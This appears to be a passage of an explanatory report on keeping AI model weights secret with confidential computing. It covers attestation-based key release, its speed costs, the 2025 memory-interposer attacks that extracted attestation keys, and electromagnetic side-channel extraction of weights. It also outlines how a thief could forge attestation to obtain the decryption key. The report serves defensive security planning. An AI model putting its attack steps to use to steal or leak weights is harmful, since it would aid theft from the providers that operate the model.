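RAND recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for most other uses. An emergency service might accept a model that stays the same for a year. A company selling a general chatbot would find this much harder to accept, because its customers expect new models and tools and it has to correct faults quickly.

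## Can hardware keep weights secret from someone who holds the machine?

Hardware can hide a model's weights from a server's administrators, but not reliably from someone who can open the server and tamper with it. Encrypted storage protects weights only while they are not in use. Newer chips also protect weights in use, with a small loss of speed if the provider tunes its software. But in 2025, researchers extracted secret keys from such chips with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Reading a large model's weights from a chip's electromagnetic signals is still far harder.

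### Why encrypted storage isn't enough

If the provider encrypts the weights on its drives (encryption at rest), someone who steals a drive or finds a forgotten backup can't read the weights without the key.

But a server normally has to decrypt the weights to compute correct answers. The small model from the first section has weights of 2 and −1, and at the point (1, 1) it computes 2 − 1 = 1. Suppose a very weak cipher adds 7 to each weight, so the drive holds 9 and 6. Those numbers would give 15 instead of 1, so the server has to subtract the 7s first. Some methods compute directly on encrypted numbers, but they are far slower.

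On an ordinary server, the decrypted weights sit in memory and travel between chips. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, list who or what could read them: the operating system, the hypervisor (the program that divides a server among customers), another customer, or someone with physical access. A provider that rents its servers has to trust the cloud company to guard against most of these risks.

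### How a server earns the key

Confidential computing protects data in use. The processor encrypts part of its memory with keys that the operating system and hypervisor never receive, and runs the provider's software inside that part. Intel's version for servers is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. NVIDIA extends the protection to its AI chips. A provider could use it to release weights as follows:

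1. The provider encrypts the weights and stores the key in a key service, a small separate system that it controls.
2. When a server starts, its processor creates a protected virtual machine and computes a fingerprint of the software in it. Changing a single line of code would change the fingerprint.
3. The AI chip checks the signatures on its own built-in software and agrees on secret session keys with the driver, the program through which the processor controls it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes this process for NVIDIA's Hopper chips.
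4. The key service sends a fresh random number. The processor and the AI chip return reports that include this number and describe their software. They sign the reports with keys that trace back to the manufacturers. This is called attestation, and the random number stops anyone from reusing an old report.
5. The key service checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software.
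6. If everything matches, the key service sends the key in a form that only this virtual machine can read.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to the AI chip over an encrypted link.

When the AI chip resets, it deletes its session keys and wipes its memory. A thief who unplugs the server and carries it away therefore gets only encrypted files.

Attestation also helps against a thief who adds code to the serving software to copy the weights, because the altered program would have the wrong fingerprint and wouldn't get the key. But attestation doesn't show that an approved program is safe. An employee who can add to the list of approved fingerprints could approve a program that leaks the weights, so changes to the list need the same two-person control as access to the weights.

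### Which parts NVIDIA's chips encrypt

A large model runs on several AI chips at once, so the weights and the data computed from them cross many links. The protection of these links has improved with each generation of NVIDIA's chips. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100, a Hopper chip, encrypts its link to the processor but not NVLink, the fast connection between AI chips. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. (*CloakLM* (2026) describes NVLink as encrypted on both generations.)

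The two papers also differ on whether the AI chip encrypts its own memory, where the weights are held most of the time. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that Blackwell does. *CloakLM* reports that both generations hold the weights there unencrypted and only control which programs may read them, because decrypting them at every use would slow the chip too much.

*CloakLM* is probably right. Asad and Grunseid write that weights stay encrypted in the memory of Blackwell chips, but their detailed list of encrypted paths includes only the links and the command channel. They also found almost no slowdown in the chip's calculations, which is consistent with unencrypted memory but could also be explained by efficient encryption hardware. A careful provider should assume that anyone who gets past the access control can read the weights. Physical access to them is still difficult because the memory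 is sealed in the same package as the chip and has no slot where an attacker could insert a device.

NVIDIA's newest platform, Vera Rubin, combines 72 AI chips and 36 processors in one rack. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among them. This should help protect models too large for a single server. NVIDIA says the platform's chips are in full production.

### The cost in speed

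Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, ran the same models with and without protection on a server with eight Blackwell B200 chips. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) makes a similar comparison on a single H100 and reports gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% as a share of the slower, protected speed. The table gives every loss as a share of the unprotected speed.

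| Work | AI chips | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Serving Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 B200 | 34–39% |
| Serving Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | 1 B200 | usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7, modified software | 4 B200s | 1.5% |
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7, modified software | 8 B200s | about 3% |
| Training | 8 B200s | 10–13% |
| Serving Mistral-7B | 1 H100 | 15% |
| Serving Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 H100 | 17% |

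Most of the slowdown with standard software comes from waiting. Each command to a protected B200 takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a 4.5-millisecond step and cut the speed by a third. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. In another test, the chip sat idle while the server copied each new token back, until a software change let it keep working during the copy.

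Encryption between AI chips causes a slowdown that software can't remove, but splitting the model over fewer chips reduces it. The slowdown also depends on the requests being served. With eight B200s, it was about 14% when answers were 256 tokens long and only a few percent when they were 2,048 tokens long.

Wang and colleagues did not investigate where their losses came from, so better software might reduce them too. A large provider with 10,000 chips would need about 310 more to make up for a 3% loss and about 2,050 more to make up for a 17% loss. Neither study tested whether the protection keeps attackers out.

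### The 2025 attacks on encrypted memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and the server's motherboard.

| Attack | Equipment | Memory type | Protection it defeated | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Protected data, which the attacker could also corrupt or replace with older versions |
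| WireTap | Second-hand electronics | DDR4 | Intel SGX | An attestation key, within 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Attestation keys and other secret keys |

SGX is an older Intel system that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. The figures for Battering RAM come from KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers built it, and The Hacker News (2025). SC Media reported the time for WireTap. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe the third attack in *TEE.fail*. It matters most for AI because it works on recent servers. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

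WireTap and TEE.fail exploit a weakness in the processors' memory encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted value. If a program repeatedly stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, an observer might see the encrypted values X, Y, X, X. The observer can't read them, but after learning that the first was "yes" can work out the rest. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel's earlier chips for personal computers didn't have this weakness. Intel accepted it on servers to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

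Reading a whole model this way would be hard, because weights take far more possible values than "yes" and "no", but it may be possible. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted weights by observing encrypted memory.

A thief would probably do better to steal an attestation key. With one from a genuine Intel processor, Chuang and colleagues could sign false reports for any machine. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation without breaking into an NVIDIA chip, by presenting a report from a different computer while their own ran AI workloads unprotected.

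Suppose a thief has copied a provider's encrypted weights and can reach the provider's key service. Without entering the provider's building, the thief could buy a server with the right type of processor, extract the processor's attestation key, and use it to pose as one of the provider's machines. If the key service accepted any genuine processor, it would then send the thief the key that decrypts the weights.

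### What the makers say

Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue fixes. Both companies had responded with software updates when the Belgian team published an earlier attack, BadRAM, in 2024. But Intel has indicated that an update can't change how its existing processors encrypt memory. Chuang and colleagues expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

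The makers designed these features for data centres, where the operator is responsible for keeping intruders away from the machines. But some customers use confidential computing because they don't want to trust the operator. Some blockchain services, for example, let anyone's computer join if it passes attestation, so an attacker can own the machine and take as long as they need to break into it.

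Encrypting more links, as Vera Rubin does, wouldn't by itself solve the problem, since all three attacks worked on memory that was already encrypted. Some blockchain services have started to check where a machine is, or to accept only processors they know are in secure places. An AI company could do the same fairly easily, because it knows which servers it uses. A key from a thief's own server would then be useless, and the thief would have to tamper with one of the servers the company uses.

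### Recovering a model from electromagnetic signals

An attacker can also measure the signals a chip gives off while it works, rather than attack the encryption. Researchers have recovered parts of models this way, mostly from small devices that they could open.

| Attack | Device | Position of the probe or antenna | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPUXtract | Google Edge TPU on a small development board | Over the chip, with the fan and heatsink removed | The model's structure, but no weights |
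| BarraCUDA | NVIDIA Jetson Nano, a small computer for devices such as cameras | Beside the chip, with the heatsink removed | 9,564 parameters from two layers |
| Kraken | NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano | At the chip | All 288 weights of one layer |
| Kraken | NVIDIA RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card | One metre away, behind glass | Strong clues to single weights |

*TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) identified the type and settings of each layer with 99.91% accuracy. The method takes about three hours per layer, so the smallest model tested, with 28 layers, would take three and a half days, and the largest, with 242, about a month. The attacker must also be able to run their own models on the device for comparison. A thief who learns the structure still has to train the network or find the weights.

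Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, recovered actual weights. They already knew the model's structure, spent ten days recording signals from the Jetson Nano, and needed about six minutes of computing per weight. Extracting 9,564 parameters would therefore take 40 days on one computer, though many computers could share the work. The whole model had millions of parameters, and they thought only a well-funded company or a state could afford to extract them all.

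At six minutes per weight, extracting a model with 500 billion weights would take 5.7 million years with one computer, or almost six years with a million computers. A data-centre chip also has many more cores than a Jetson, so an attacker might need several probes for each chip, and a large model runs on many chips. The attacker would have to remove the cooling without overheating the chips, too. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues say that physical access to small devices enables attacks that aren't feasible in a data centre.

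A second team led by Horvath has since looked for signals at a distance. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) aimed an antenna at a graphics card running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They assumed they already knew seven neighbouring weights and tried to find the eighth among 5,106 possible values. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first in one test, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. The signal is real, but the researchers say exploiting it is not yet practical. Metal shielding, which the most secure sites should have anyway, would block it.

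These attacks could become practical sooner against an adjusted version of a public model, because the thief again needs only the differences from the original. Extracting ten million changed weights would take about six weeks on 1,000 computers at BarraCUDA's speed. This estimate is optimistic for the attacker, since a language model's weights are harder to separate from one another than an image model's.

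Keys remain a much easier target than weights. They are shorter, and *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) points out that the signals from a model's weights can also differ from layer to layer. Confidential computing makes the secrecy of the weights depend on a few keys, so the attacks on memory are more worrying for data centres than BarraCUDA or TPUXtract.

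### How much trust in the host remains

Confidential computing is most useful to a provider that rents its servers, because it shuts out many people whom the provider has never met.

| Who wants the weights | Encrypted storage only | Confidential computing as well |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who finds an old drive | Gets nothing useful | Gets nothing useful |
| An administrator at the cloud company, working remotely | Can read the weights in memory | Needs a flaw in the protection |
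| A technician who can fit an interposer and control the operating system | Can read the weights in memory | Can probably obtain keys |
| An employee of the provider who approves software | Can approve a program that leaks | Can approve a program that leaks |

A remote administrator could exploit some known flaws. Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a 2023 attack that used only software to defeat part of AMD's protection, and a 2025 flaw that let an attacker load malicious code into AMD processors. Chipmakers can often fix such flaws with updates, so a key service should refuse servers that haven't installed them. TEE.fail, however, worked on fully updated Intel machines.

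Physical attackers are harder to exclude. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), TEE.fail takes about three minutes and requires control of the operating system's core. A burglar is unlikely to have that control, but the host has it by default. The draft SL5 standard gives guards five minutes to answer an alarm, which is longer than the attack takes, so locked doors and cages still have to slow an intruder down.

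A missing server is less dangerous than one that somebody alters and returns to service, because the provider can strike the missing server off its list, while the altered one may pass attestation and receive the key as usual. Technicians normally switch a server off before they change its memory, so an unexplained shutdown can be a warning. The key service could withhold the key after any such shutdown until two people had inspected the machine, although if the provider rents the server, those people probably work for the host.
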